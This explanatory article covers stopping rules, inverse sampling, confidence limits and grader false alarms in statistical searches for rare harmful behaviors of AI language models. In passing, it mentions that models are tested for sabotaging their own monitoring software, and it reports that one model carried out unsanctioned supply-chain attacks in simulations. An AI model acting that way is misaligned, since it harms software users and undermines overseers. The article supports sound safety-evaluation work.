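# Optional stopping and sequential sampling in the search for rare model behaviors

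## What is a stopping rule, and why does it matter for rare behaviors?

A stopping rule is a rule for deciding, from the data so far, whether to take another observation or stop. "Run 1,000 tests, then stop" is a stopping rule, and so is "keep going until something turns up". Statisticians have studied such rules since the 1940s under the name of sequential analysis, which covers any investigation whose size depends on the results along the way. Sequential analysis has recently become useful in testing AI language models. Before a developer releases a model, evaluators run it many times to learn whether, and how often, it does something harmful, such as giving instructions for a weapon or sabotaging the software that monitors it. Such behaviors may occur once in a thousand runs or once in a million, and evaluators often decide when to stop by looking at the results.

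### A model run as a yes-or-no trial

In the simplest statistical picture, such a search is like repeatedly flipping a coin that very rarely lands heads. Each sample is one run of the model on one prompt or task. A grader (a person, a program or another model) decides whether the behavior occurred. If the grader records the behavior, the sample is a hit. The hit rate, *p*, is the probability that one sample is a hit. A clean run is a series of samples without a hit, counted from the start of testing.

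A hit rate depends on the distribution of prompts and settings used to measure it. A model may deceive far more often on prompts that testers wrote to provoke deception than on ordinary customer-service questions, so "3 hits in 1,000" means little until the evaluator says where the 1,000 came from.

Most textbook formulas also assume that samples are independent, meaning that once *p* is known, the outcome of one sample gives no information about the outcome of any other. An evaluator comes close to this by drawing a new prompt at random for every sample and starting the model each time with an empty memory. Samples are not independent in this sense when the evaluator runs ten prompts a hundred times each. If one of the ten happens to provoke the behavior, the hits cluster on that prompt, and the 1,000 samples carry much less information about prompts in general than 1,000 different prompts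 would. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes evaluation data as nested in this way, with repeated responses to each prompt, several prompts in each task, and several tasks in each broader domain.

### Tests, errors and intervals

To show that a hit rate exceeds some tolerable level, an evaluator usually starts with the opposite claim, called the null hypothesis, for instance that the hit rate is at most 1 in 2,000. The evaluator then computes a p-value, which is a different quantity from the hit rate, although both are written with the letter p. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) define the p-value as the probability that the chosen measure of discrepancy would have been at least as large as it was if the null hypothesis and every other assumption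 of the analysis were correct. They warn against reading it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation already assumes that it is.

Ramdas and Wang (2025) give a small example in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*. An investigator tosses a coin eight times and gets seven heads, with the one tail on the third toss. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. Eight tosses of a fair coin can produce 256 equally likely sequences, and nine contain at least seven heads, so the p-value is 9/256, or about 0.035. By a common convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less is "statistically significant", so the investigator rejects the null hypothesis.

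A test can reject a true null hypothesis or fail to reject a false one. The false positive rate, or type I error rate, is the probability of rejecting the null when it is true, and the 0.05 threshold is meant to hold it to 5%. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false. Power grows with the number of samples and with the distance between the true rate and the null, and it is usually low in searches for rare behaviors. If the true hit rate is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who takes 1,000 samples will see no hits about 90% of the time.

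A 95% confidence interval estimates the hit rate by giving the range of rates that a test at the 5% level would not reject. For 3 hits in a fixed 1,000 samples, the standard exact method gives an interval from about 0.06% to 0.87%. The upper end is about fourteen times the lower, so three hits establish little about the true rate. The "95%" means that if many evaluators used the method correctly, on average 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Greenland and colleagues note that Jerzy Neyman, who devised the construction, stressed that this coverage applies to a long series of intervals, not to any single one.

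### Why the stopping rule is part of the procedure

All of these quantities are frequencies in imagined repetitions of the procedure. A false positive rate of 5% means that if someone repeated the whole procedure many times while the null hypothesis was true, one repetition in twenty would end in a rejection. To calculate this rate, one has to know what the investigator would have done in each repetition, including when they would have stopped.

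The last five of the eight coin tosses were all heads. Suppose the experimenter had planned to keep tossing until five heads came in a row, rather than to stop after eight tosses. The natural p-value is then the probability that a fair coin produces such a streak by the eighth toss. Twenty of the 256 possible sequences do so, and the p-value becomes 0.078, which many researchers would call insignificant. The results are the same under both plans, so, as Ramdas and Wang note, a scientist who receives only those results cannot tell which p-value applies.

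Many people find it strange at first that the evidence in eight tosses should depend on a plan in somebody's head. This school of statistics treats the p-value as describing the whole procedure, and two people who would have stopped at different times followed different procedures. Greenland and colleagues make the related point that a small p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false, or that the investigator departed from the protocol the calculation assumed. The objection persists, and it has led some statisticians to look for measures of evidence that come out the same under either plan.

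The guarantee of a fixed-sample test holds only if the investigator set the sample size without regard to the results. Optional stopping means letting the results decide when to stop and then analyzing them as if the sample size had been fixed. *Big little lies*, a compendium of ways researchers obtain significant p-values when there is no real effect, describes the typical case, in which a researcher repeats a test as data accumulate and stops at the first significant result or at some maximum sample size. *Experimenter evidence unmasking as a confound in optional stopping* (2025) uses the term more broadly for any stop based on interim results, including stops under a sound rule that the researcher chose beforehand. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates stopping based on the data, which is harmless, from ignoring that stop in the analysis, which is harmful.

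Optional stopping is common among trained scientists. John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed over 2,000 academic psychologists for *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices* (2012). In the ordinary version of the survey, 55.9% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant, and 15.6% admitted to stopping earlier than planned because they had found the result they were looking for. Among respondents told that more truthful answers would lead to larger charitable donations, the figures were 58.0% and 22.5%. Those who admitted to either practice mostly thought it was defensible.

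### Three evaluators, one result

Suppose three evaluators test the same model on the same distribution of prompts, and each reports 3 hits in 1,000 samples. The first evaluator decided in advance to take exactly 1,000 samples. The second decided to sample until the third hit, which came on sample 1,000. The third evaluator ran a fixed-sample test of the null hypothesis that the hit rate is at most 1 in 2,000 after every 100 samples, and planned to stop as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05. Each inspection of the accumulating data at which testing may stop is called a look, and this evaluator stopped at the tenth look.

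| Stopping rule | Set in advance | Left to chance | What a repetition might have given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 1,000 samples | Number of samples | Number of hits | No hits in 1,000, or 7 in 1,000 |
| Stop at the third hit | Number of hits | Number of samples | 3 hits in 400, or 3 in 2,600 |
| Stop at the first significant look | Timing of looks, threshold | Both numbers | 2 hits in 300, or no stop after 5,000 |

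The ordinary formulas apply unchanged for the evaluator with the fixed sample size. They would also apply for someone whose computing budget ran out at 1,000 samples regardless of the results, because that limit doesn't depend on the hits.

The evaluator who waited for the third hit was bound to report exactly three hits, the last of them on the final sample, so only the number of samples is informative about the rate. This is a legitimate design called inverse sampling, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1945 for estimating a probability, and it has its own formulas. An evaluator who divides hits by samples as if the sample size had been fixed will overstate the rate on average, most severely when stopping at the first hit.

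Stopping at significance does more damage to a fixed-sample test. An evaluator who stopped at the tenth look would have taken an eleventh if the result had not been significant. Each extra look is another chance for a random cluster of hits to push the p-value below the threshold, so the true false positive rate can be well above the nominal one. The evaluator also reports the behavior's rate at a moment chosen because the count looked high.

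Nothing in the transcripts or totals distinguishes these three reports, so a reader can interpret "3 in 1,000" only if the evaluator also states the stopping rule. The first of the six requirements for authors in *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) is to choose the rule for ending data collection before collection begins, and to report it. The requirement allows arbitrary rules, such as collecting as many observations as possible before the end of the semester.

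### Why evaluators of rare behaviors stop on the data

A search for a rare behavior has no natural end, so someone has to decide when a run of samples without the behavior is long enough. The estimated rate of a common behavior settles down as samples accumulate, but the count for a rare one may stay at zero for weeks and then jump.

Money adds to the pressure, especially in tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. According to Pilditch, a single task in some agentic benchmarks uses hundreds of US dollars' worth of tokens, the units of text for which developers charge. At an illustrative $200 a run, the 1,000 samples in the running example would cost $200,000. Some frontier evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a post that accompanies Pilditch's paper. These costs give an evaluator who thinks the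 answer is already clear a good reason not to buy more samples.

If the question is whether a model can do something at all, one success in many attempts differs in kind from no successes, as Pilditch observes, and AISI notes that one rare success can be the whole point of a test. Provided the grader was right, a single hit proves that the hit rate is above zero, but it gives very little information about how far above. Many published findings are about how high the rate is. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others will install) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. One confirmed attack by each model could not have supported that comparison of rates.

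There are legitimate reasons to use the results so far to decide when to stop. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) quotes the statistician George Barnard, who wrote in 1946 that sequential methods "make us stop work just as soon as we have enough evidence". But an evaluator may also stop before the behavior has had a reasonable chance to appear, and this danger is greater for rare behaviors than for common ones.

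How much that matters depends on how many people will use the model. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployment on perhaps billions of queries a day. If the hit rate is one in a million, an evaluator who draws 1,000 samples will see no hits 99.9% of the time, while a billion queries from the same distribution would yield about 1,000 hits every day. The paper extrapolates from the smaller scale to the larger by estimating how likely individual queries are to produce harmful answers, then projecting how the worst risk grows with the number of queries. In tests on dangerous information, with projections from, for example, 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful for planning, but a factor of ten either way is a wide margin when nobody has observed the hits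 being forecast.

### From ordnance to language models

Part of the idea came first from industrial inspection. In 1929 Harold Dodge and Harry Romig proposed judging a batch of goods on a small sample and drawing a larger one only in borderline cases. The formal theory came out of weapons testing in the Second World War, when a US Navy officer asked for a rule, fixed beforehand, that would allow a long firing trial to end early. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman worked on the problem before handing it to Abraham Wald. According to Wallis's recollections, reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wald at first expected any such test to be weaker than the existing ones, but telephoned a day later to say that the opposite was true. The government kept the results secret for a time, and Wald (1945) then published them in *Sequential Tests of Statistical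 Hypotheses*. Peter Armitage, a British medical statistician, brought sequential methods into clinical trials in the 1950s, and according to Wojton and colleagues they are now used frequently there. Psychologists came to the subject through its misuse. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) date their field's methodological reckoning to 2010–2012, when Simmons and colleagues used everyday flexibility in collecting and analyzing data to "show" that hearing a Beatles song made students almost a year and a half younger. The replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings did not hold up when others repeated the work, helped revive interest in methods that tolerate unplanned stops, which Ramdas and Wang gathered into a book in 2025. In model evaluation the question is more recent still. Pilditch wrote in August 2026 that most evaluators still report single scores without systematic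 measures of uncertainty, and released a tool, optstop, that ends sampling once an estimate is precise or stable enough and requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

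## What does stopping at the first sighting do to the estimated rate?

Many searches for a rare behavior end when it first appears. Evaluators who then report the rate as 1 divided by the number of samples will, on average, overstate it several times over. If the first hit comes on sample 200, for example, they would report 1 in 200, or 0.5%. This is the value of the true rate *p* that makes 199 misses followed by a hit most probable. The same would hold if the evaluator had fixed the number of samples at 200 beforehand, which matters a good deal to Bayesian statisticians.

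### The bias of 1/N

Let *N* be the number of the sample on which the first hit comes. For *N* to equal *n*, the evaluator must see *n* − 1 samples without a hit and then one with a hit, which has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected value of 1/*N* is the average of all possible reports, each weighted by its probability:

E[1/N] = p × (1 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/3 + (1 − p)³/4 + …) = p ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

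The sum in brackets is a standard series for the natural logarithm, ln. Dividing the result by *p* gives the factor by which the estimate overstates the rate on average, ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which grows without limit as the behavior gets rarer.

| True hit rate | Median *N* | Average of 1/*N* | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 4.7% | 4.7 times |
| 0.1% | 693 | 0.69% | 6.9 times |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 0.092% | 9.2 times |

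Stopping at the first sighting inflates the estimated rate on average, by a factor that grows by about 2.3 with each tenfold fall in the true rate. An evaluator can't correct the estimate by dividing it by a constant, because the right divisor depends on the unknown true rate.

Early hits cause most of the upward bias. At a true rate of 0.1%, half of all searches end by sample 693, and a search that ends at that sample gives an estimate of 0.14%, only 0.04 percentage points too high. But about one search in ten ends within 100 samples and gives an estimate of 1% or more. One in a hundred ends within ten samples and gives at least 10%, and one in a thousand gets a hit on the first sample and gives 100%. The searches that end within 100 samples contribute about three quarters of the 0.69% average. Long searches can't offset them because an estimated rate can't fall below zero. A search that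 ends at sample 5,000 gives 0.02%, which is 0.08 percentage points too low, while one that ends at sample 10 is 9.9 points too high.

The waiting time *N* does not have this bias. Its average is exactly 1/*p*, or 1,000 samples in this case, and the error arises only when the evaluator converts a single waiting time into a rate. If twenty evaluators each stop at their first hit, the average of their reported rates tends to be about seven times too high. Dividing their twenty hits by their total number of samples gives a rate that is only about 5% too high on average.

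Small sampling budgets make the overestimate worse when evaluators report only successful searches. Suppose they look for many behaviors, each with a true rate of 0.1%, and give up on any that hasn't appeared within 100 samples. About nine in ten searches find nothing. The rest give estimates at least ten times the true rate, with an average above 5%.

### What one sighting establishes

A valid confidence interval after a single hit is very wide. George and Elston (1993), in *Confidence limits based on the first occurrence of an event*, addressed the same problem for the first case of a condition in a medical database. They based the interval on the geometric distribution, the distribution of *N* given above.

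If the first hit comes at sample 200, the lower end of the 95% interval is the rate p at which only 2.5% of searches would have had a hit by then. Solving 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.025 gives about 0.013%. The upper end is the rate at which only 2.5% of searches would have gone 199 samples without a hit. Solving (1 − p)¹⁹⁹ = 0.025 gives about 1.8%, roughly 145 times the lower end.

If the evaluator had fixed 200 samples in advance and seen one hit, the lower limit would be the same, but the upper limit would be about 2.75%. George and Elston found that, in general, the two methods share a lower limit and the interval for a first occurrence has the smaller upper limit.

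A shortcut gives the upper limit alone. If *n* samples without a hit come before the first hit, the range from 0 to 3/*n* contains the true rate in about 95% of searches. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* describes a check of this rule on 10,000 simulated production lines at each of three defect rates between 0.1% and 0.3%. The range contained the true rate about 95% of the time at each defect rate. With 199 samples before the hit, the shortcut gives 1.5%, which is lower than 1.8% because the shortcut puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

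A single genuine sighting refutes a claim that the behavior is impossible under the tested prompts and settings, but it is a poor basis for predicting how often users will encounter it. The interval allows for about 130 to about 18,000 occurrences in a million queries from the same distribution.

### Waiting for more than one hit

The standard remedy is to keep sampling after the first sighting. *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945) gives the example of a biologist who counts 1,000 blood corpuscles. The biologist might estimate that one type makes up 20%, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 1.3 percentage points, and that another makes up 1%, with a standard error of 0.31 points. Haldane considered the first estimate needlessly precise for many purposes, and the second too vague to distinguish 1% from 2%. Someone who doesn't know the rate beforehand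 can't choose a sample size that avoids both faults.

The relative precision of a rare count depends almost entirely on the number of hits, so inverse sampling fixes that number, *r*, in advance. Let *N* now be the number of samples needed to get *r* hits. Haldane's *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945) proves that (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of *p*, meaning its average over many repetitions equals *p*.

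Subtracting 1 from both counts leaves out the last sample, which is always a hit, and gives *r* − 1 hits in *N* − 1 samples. Multiplying (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1) by the probability that hit number *r* comes on sample *n* gives *p* times the probability that hit number *r* − 1 comes on sample *n* − 1. The probabilities multiplied by *p* add up to 1 over all *n*, so the estimate averages *p*.

In the running example, the evaluator who sampled until the third hit, which came on sample 1,000, should report 2/999, or 0.20%. Under this stopping rule, the plain ratio, here 3/1,000, is about 50% too high on average, but the excess falls to about 9% if the evaluator waits for the twelfth hit instead. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.72% for the evaluator who waited for the third hit, and from 0.06% to 0.87% for one who fixed 1,000 samples in advance.

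At *r* = 1 Haldane's formula breaks down, since it gives zero whenever *N* is above 1, and no other formula can rescue it. Write g(n) for the rate that the evaluator will report if the first hit comes on sample *n*. For the average report to equal *p*, the following must hold at every value of *p*:

g(1) + g(2)(1 − p) + g(3)(1 − p)² + … = 1

The only solution is g(1) = 1 with all the other reports equal to zero. The only unbiased estimate is therefore 100% if the first sample is a hit and 0% if it isn't. An evaluator who first saw the behavior on sample 200 would have to report a rate of 0%, even though the behavior had occurred. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2024) restates a more general 1959 theorem by Morris DeGroot that determines which quantities have unbiased estimates under this kind of sampling.

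One of those quantities is the logarithm of the rate, even at *r* = 1. In *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) estimate it to fit computer models of human choices, running a simulation until it reproduces what a participant did. Their estimate of ln *p* is −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), and its variance never exceeds π²/6, however small *p* is. For a first hit at sample 200, the estimate is −5.87, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.28%. Its standard deviation can be as large as 1.28, or a factor of 3.6 in either direction. Converting the logarithm back into a rate reintroduces some upward bias. The method is therefore better suited to averaging orders of magnitude over many searches than to quoting a single rate.

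### The price of a given precision

Haldane's rule also limits the estimate's relative mean squared error, which is the average squared error divided by *p*². Mendo and Hernando (2010), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, cite proofs that this error stays below 1/(r − 2) for every *r* of 3 or more, whatever *p* is. No fixed sample size can guarantee such a limit, because at a low enough rate almost every sample of that size would contain no hits.

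The condition that *r* be at least 3 is necessary because with two hits, the estimate's relative error grows without limit as the behavior gets rarer, although the estimate is still unbiased. At a true rate of 0.1%, the relative error is already about 240%. For larger *r*, Mendo (2010) shows in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* that the relative error approaches 1/(r − 2) as *p* falls toward zero, so evaluators of rare behaviors should expect errors about as large as the bound allows.

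The average cost is r/p samples. In the table, "relative error" is the square root of the bound.

| Hits required | Relative error below | Average samples at *p* = 0.1% | Average samples at *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 6 | 50% | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 12 | 32% | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| 27 | 20% | 27,000 | 270,000 |
| 102 | 10% | 102,000 | 1,020,000 |

Whether collecting twelve hits is affordable depends on the kind of test. Taking 12,000 samples costs $12 if each is a short chat reply at a tenth of a cent, but $2.4 million if each is a long agent task at the $200 a run assumed earlier.

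The evaluator also can't know in advance how many samples the search will need. With *r* = 12 and a true rate of 0.1%, the number of samples has a standard deviation of about 3,500, and roughly one search in twenty needs more than 18,000. Most evaluators will therefore want a cap on the total. A cap weakens the guarantees, which assume that the search always continues until the *r*th hit, and a search that reaches the cap with no hits needs a different analysis.

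Some evaluators would rather be able to say that an estimate is probably within a certain factor of the true rate. Mendo and Hernando worked out the highest confidence that any estimate can guarantee under this stopping rule. With ten hits, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the estimate is within a factor of about 1.9. An evaluator who wants 90% confidence of being within a factor of 1.5 needs seventeen hits. The estimates that achieve this differ slightly from Haldane's because they are chosen to maximize the guaranteed confidence, and they are no longer exactly unbiased.

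For the rarest behaviors, collecting even three hits would take too many samples to be practical. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often language models of one, two and four layers, far smaller than commercial systems, would choose a particular unlikely token as their next output. They studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At a probability of one in ten million, waiting for twelve hits would take 120 million samples on average.

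The method replaces the rare event with a chain of less rare ones. The program keeps the internal states of the model that come closest to producing the token, generates variations on them, raises the threshold and repeats. Multiplying the proportions that pass each threshold gives an estimate of the rare event's probability. The method had less bias than the strongest existing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer one. It needs access to the model's internals and a running measure of how close the model is to the behavior. That measure is easy to define for a single token, but it is not clear what it would be for something like sabotage during a long task.

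### When the first hit is a false alarm

The calculations so far assume that every hit is real. But a grader sometimes flags a sample that doesn't show the behavior, and when the behavior is rare enough, these false positives outnumber the real cases.

Suppose the behavior occurs in 0.01% of samples, and the grader detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million samples, 100 contain the behavior and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the remaining 999,900. Since 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags are real, the first flagged sample has about an 8% chance of being real. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes, in a discussion of flags for violent offenders, that doctors have long known the same problem from screening for rare diseases, where even a good test produces many false alarms.

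This grader raises its first flag after about 920 samples on average, while the first correct detection would take about 11,000. An evaluator who stops at the first flag and reports 1/*N* will report 0.74% on average, which is 74 times the true rate. An evaluator who waits for more flags can use Haldane's formula to get an unbiased estimate of the flag rate, but that rate is about 0.11%, still eleven times the rate of the behavior.

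In principle the evaluator can subtract the false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents a classical correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the detection and false alarm rates on samples that humans have also labeled, and including the uncertainty in both in the final interval. This works well for common outcomes, but for rare ones the false alarm rate must be known very precisely. An evaluator who runs the grader on 10,000 samples known not to contain the behavior should expect ten false alarms, give or take three. If there are twelve, the formula gives a true rate of about −0.01%.

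False alarm rates can also change suddenly. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the monitoring of AI products for schools at MagicSchool, where language models grade the output for faults such as factual errors. When a vendor upgraded one grading model, the share of outputs that passed the accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not become less accurate. A search that began that morning would have recorded a false first sighting almost at once.

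### Checking the flagged samples

A better approach is to check every flagged sample again and stop only when a flag is confirmed. If a second grader has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first grader's, about 99% of confirmed flags are real. This adds little grading, because the second grader sees only flagged samples, about thirteen for every one it confirms. Most of the extra work is sampling. The search takes about 12,000 samples on average to reach its first confirmed flag, because it no longer stops at a false alarm. The two graders together also detect only 81% of real cases, so a rate that counts only confirmed flags will be somewhat low.

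The 99% figure depends heavily on the two graders being independent. The next table keeps the second grader's detection rate at 90% and varies the share of the first grader's false alarms that the second grader also accepts.

| False alarms that the second grader accepts | Confirmed flags that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 99% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 14% |

The evidence on AI graders points toward the lower rows. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three leading models from different companies to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so at these error rates, when one model was wrong, another was wrong on the same item about 60% of the time. Choosing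 a grader from another company didn't help much. Pairing a leading model with a smaller open-weight one (a model whose parameters anyone can download) reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the smaller models were much less accurate.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge logical relations between sentences and scored them against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The nine models carried about as much information as two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Both experiments used tasks on which mistakes are common, so neither shows how much errors would overlap for a grader with a 0.1% false alarm rate. An evaluator would have to measure that overlap on flagged samples from the actual search.

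In ordinary use, second checks remove many flags. At MagicSchool, Rohlfs and colleagues had a second model review 140,000 failures that the graders had flagged in 2.5 million evaluations, and it did not corroborate 94% of them. They then counted a sample as a failure only if the grader failed it on every one of up to five repeated runs, chose the grading model separately for each type of fault, and rewrote the instructions to reserve failure for clear cases. On a benchmark of 2,482 invented cases, the share of flags that were real rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002) to 48.9% (43 of 88).

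The study can't show how much of this came from the repeated runs alone, and the audit before the changes was less thorough than the one after. Even so, about half of the flags that remained after the new system's filtering were wrong. Repeated runs remove a grader's random mistakes, but if the grader consistently misreads a certain kind of answer, the same error will appear in all five runs.

Stricter confirmation can also discard real sightings, since a single lenient run is enough to clear a sample. Rohlfs and colleagues tested for this with 570 deliberately blatant failures, and the new system caught all of them. However, one type of fault had only twelve test cases, the fewest of any, and a perfect score on twelve is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. Blatant cases are also weak evidence of how the system handles subtle ones. Its designers accept the risk of losing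 real sightings because the flags go to analysts who are deciding how to improve a product. They say the same rule would be wrong for moderation that has to act on each message.

In a search for a dangerous behavior, missing a real case may be far worse than having to read a dozen transcripts. A person can usually read all the flagged samples, since even a search that continues to twelve confirmed hits at these rates would produce only about 160 flags in some 146,000 samples. Reading them can settle whether the behavior occurred in those samples, but the evaluator has to draw new ones to learn whether it will occur again.

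## What can be concluded when the budget runs out with no sighting?

A search may also run out of money before the grader flags any samples. The evaluator can then put an upper limit on the hit rate, but can't conclude that it is zero.

### The upper limit after a clean run

At a hit rate *p*, the probability of *n* samples without a hit is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

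(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent samples produce no hits, the 95% upper confidence limit on the behavior's rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because any higher rate would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, since −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 1,000 clean samples it is 0.299%. To exclude a rate of 0.1%, an evaluator needs 2,995 clean samples, which is ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) rounded up.

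The limit applies to hits the grader records. If the grader detects 90% of real cases, 2,995 clean samples rule out true rates above about 0.11%, not 0.1%.

Even a small run with no sightings can be enough if the evaluator set a loose tolerance beforehand. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a check of an automated evaluation method on 20 components that had no real effect to find. The method wrongly accepted none of them, which puts the upper limit on its false acceptance rate at 13.9%. That is below the 20% tolerance set in advance, so the method passed. The paper claims only that the rate is limited, not that it is zero.

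An evaluator may recalculate the limit after every sample and stop at any point before the first hit, without the usual problem of optional stopping. The limit wrongly excludes the true rate *p* only if it drops below *p* before the first hit, which takes more than ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) samples. The probability of going that long without a hit is at most 5%. If the true rate is 0.1%, an error requires the first 2,995 samples to be clean. Continuing to 10,000 adds no further chance of error, because a run that is clean at 10,000 was already clean at 2,995.

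This protection ends at the first hit. The evaluator may keep the lowest limit reached before the hit, using the shortcut from the previous section, but can't lower it further with the ordinary formulas. Suppose an evaluator declares the rate to be below 0.1% after 2,995 clean samples or, failing that, after 4,742 samples with one hit or 6,294 with two. Each of these is a valid 95% test if the evaluator commits to it alone. If the evaluator uses them one after another, a model whose true rate is 0.1% passes about 9.4% of the time. Some wider intervals remain valid after a hit, and a later section explains them.

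### Restarting until clean

A more serious error is to discard the samples after a hit and start a new run, which an evaluator might do after blaming the hit on an odd prompt or a temporary software fault. A model with a true rate of 0.1% passes the 2,995-sample test 5% of the time, but given ten attempts, it passes at least once 40% of the time.

If an evaluator starts again after every hit, a model that shows the behavior in 0.1% of samples is certain to pass eventually. Getting 2,995 clean samples in a row will take about 19,000 samples on average, including about 19 hits. All the samples together point to a rate of about 0.1%, which the last 2,995 alone appear to exclude.

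Restarting the test mostly helps models pass when their true rate is near the tolerance. A model with a true rate of 0.2% has about a 2.5% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts, and at 1% the chance is negligible. A model allowed ten attempts could therefore pass with a rate somewhat above the tolerance, but is very unlikely to pass with one ten times as high.

An evaluator may understandably want to restart after a hit, because good models can fail the test too. A model with a true rate of 0.01%, ten times better than required, still fails the 2,995-sample test about a quarter of the time. The evaluator can instead plan from the outset to take 4,742 samples and allow one hit. A model with a true rate of 0.1% still has a 5% chance of passing, while the better model passes about 92% of the time. This plan takes 58% more samples, but it removes the reason to restart after a single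 unlucky hit.

### Testing one version after another

Retesting is different when the developer has retrained the model to fix the behavior. The old hits came from the earlier version, so the count should start again for the new one. But if the fixes made no difference, testing ten such versions is statistically the same as testing one version ten times, and the evaluator usually can't tell beforehand which fixes will work.

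One solution is to cap the total probability of error at, say, 5% and give each version a share of it. A version with share *a* passes if its first ln(a)/ln(1 − p) samples, rounded up, are all clean, where p is 0.1%. The probability of ever passing a version whose rate is 0.1% or more is then at most 5%, however many versions the developer submits.

| Way of dividing a 5% budget | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 10 |
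|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for ten versions | 5,296 | 5,296 | 5,296 | 5,296 |
| Half of what remains each time | 3,688 | 4,380 | 5,073 | 9,923 |
| 5% / (k(k + 1)) for version *k* | 3,688 | 4,786 | 5,478 | 7,693 |

Each entry is the number of clean samples needed to exclude a rate of 0.1%. The last two schemes always leave some of the error rate for another version, so they suit a developer who can't say how many versions there will be. The required number of samples grows only logarithmically as a version's share of the error rate shrinks, so equal shares for ten versions need about 77% more samples per version than a single test at 5%.

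Each version needs newly drawn prompts. If the developer trained the fix on the prompts that produced the earlier hits, a clean result on those prompts is weak evidence about others.

### How far a clean result should change one's mind

An upper limit on the hit rate excludes higher rates, but it doesn't measure how much more confident an evaluator should be that the model is safe. To measure that, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses: the risk is elevated, with a hit rate of, for example, 0.1%, or it is acceptable, with half that rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. The odds between the hypotheses should change by that factor.

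Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the largest factor by which any one result could change the odds within a fixed budget. The strongest possible evidence of safety is a run that uses the whole budget without a sighting. With a budget of 100,000 samples, even that run can't double the odds in favor of the acceptable rate if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Doubling the budget would only halve that boundary.

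The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the clean result must shift the odds a hundredfold. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean samples when the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

The analysis also compares a clean result with a single hit. With 520 samples (the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests), the two carry equal weight when the elevated rate is about 0.13%. Above that rate, the clean result carries more weight. The table below shows the comparison as changes in the odds.

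| Elevated rate (acceptable rate is half) | No hits in 520 | One hit in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 times toward acceptable | 6.8 times toward acceptable |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times toward acceptable | 1.8 times toward acceptable |
| 0.2% | 1.7 times toward acceptable | 1.2 times toward elevated |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times toward acceptable | 1.5 times toward elevated |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times toward acceptable | 1.95 times toward elevated |

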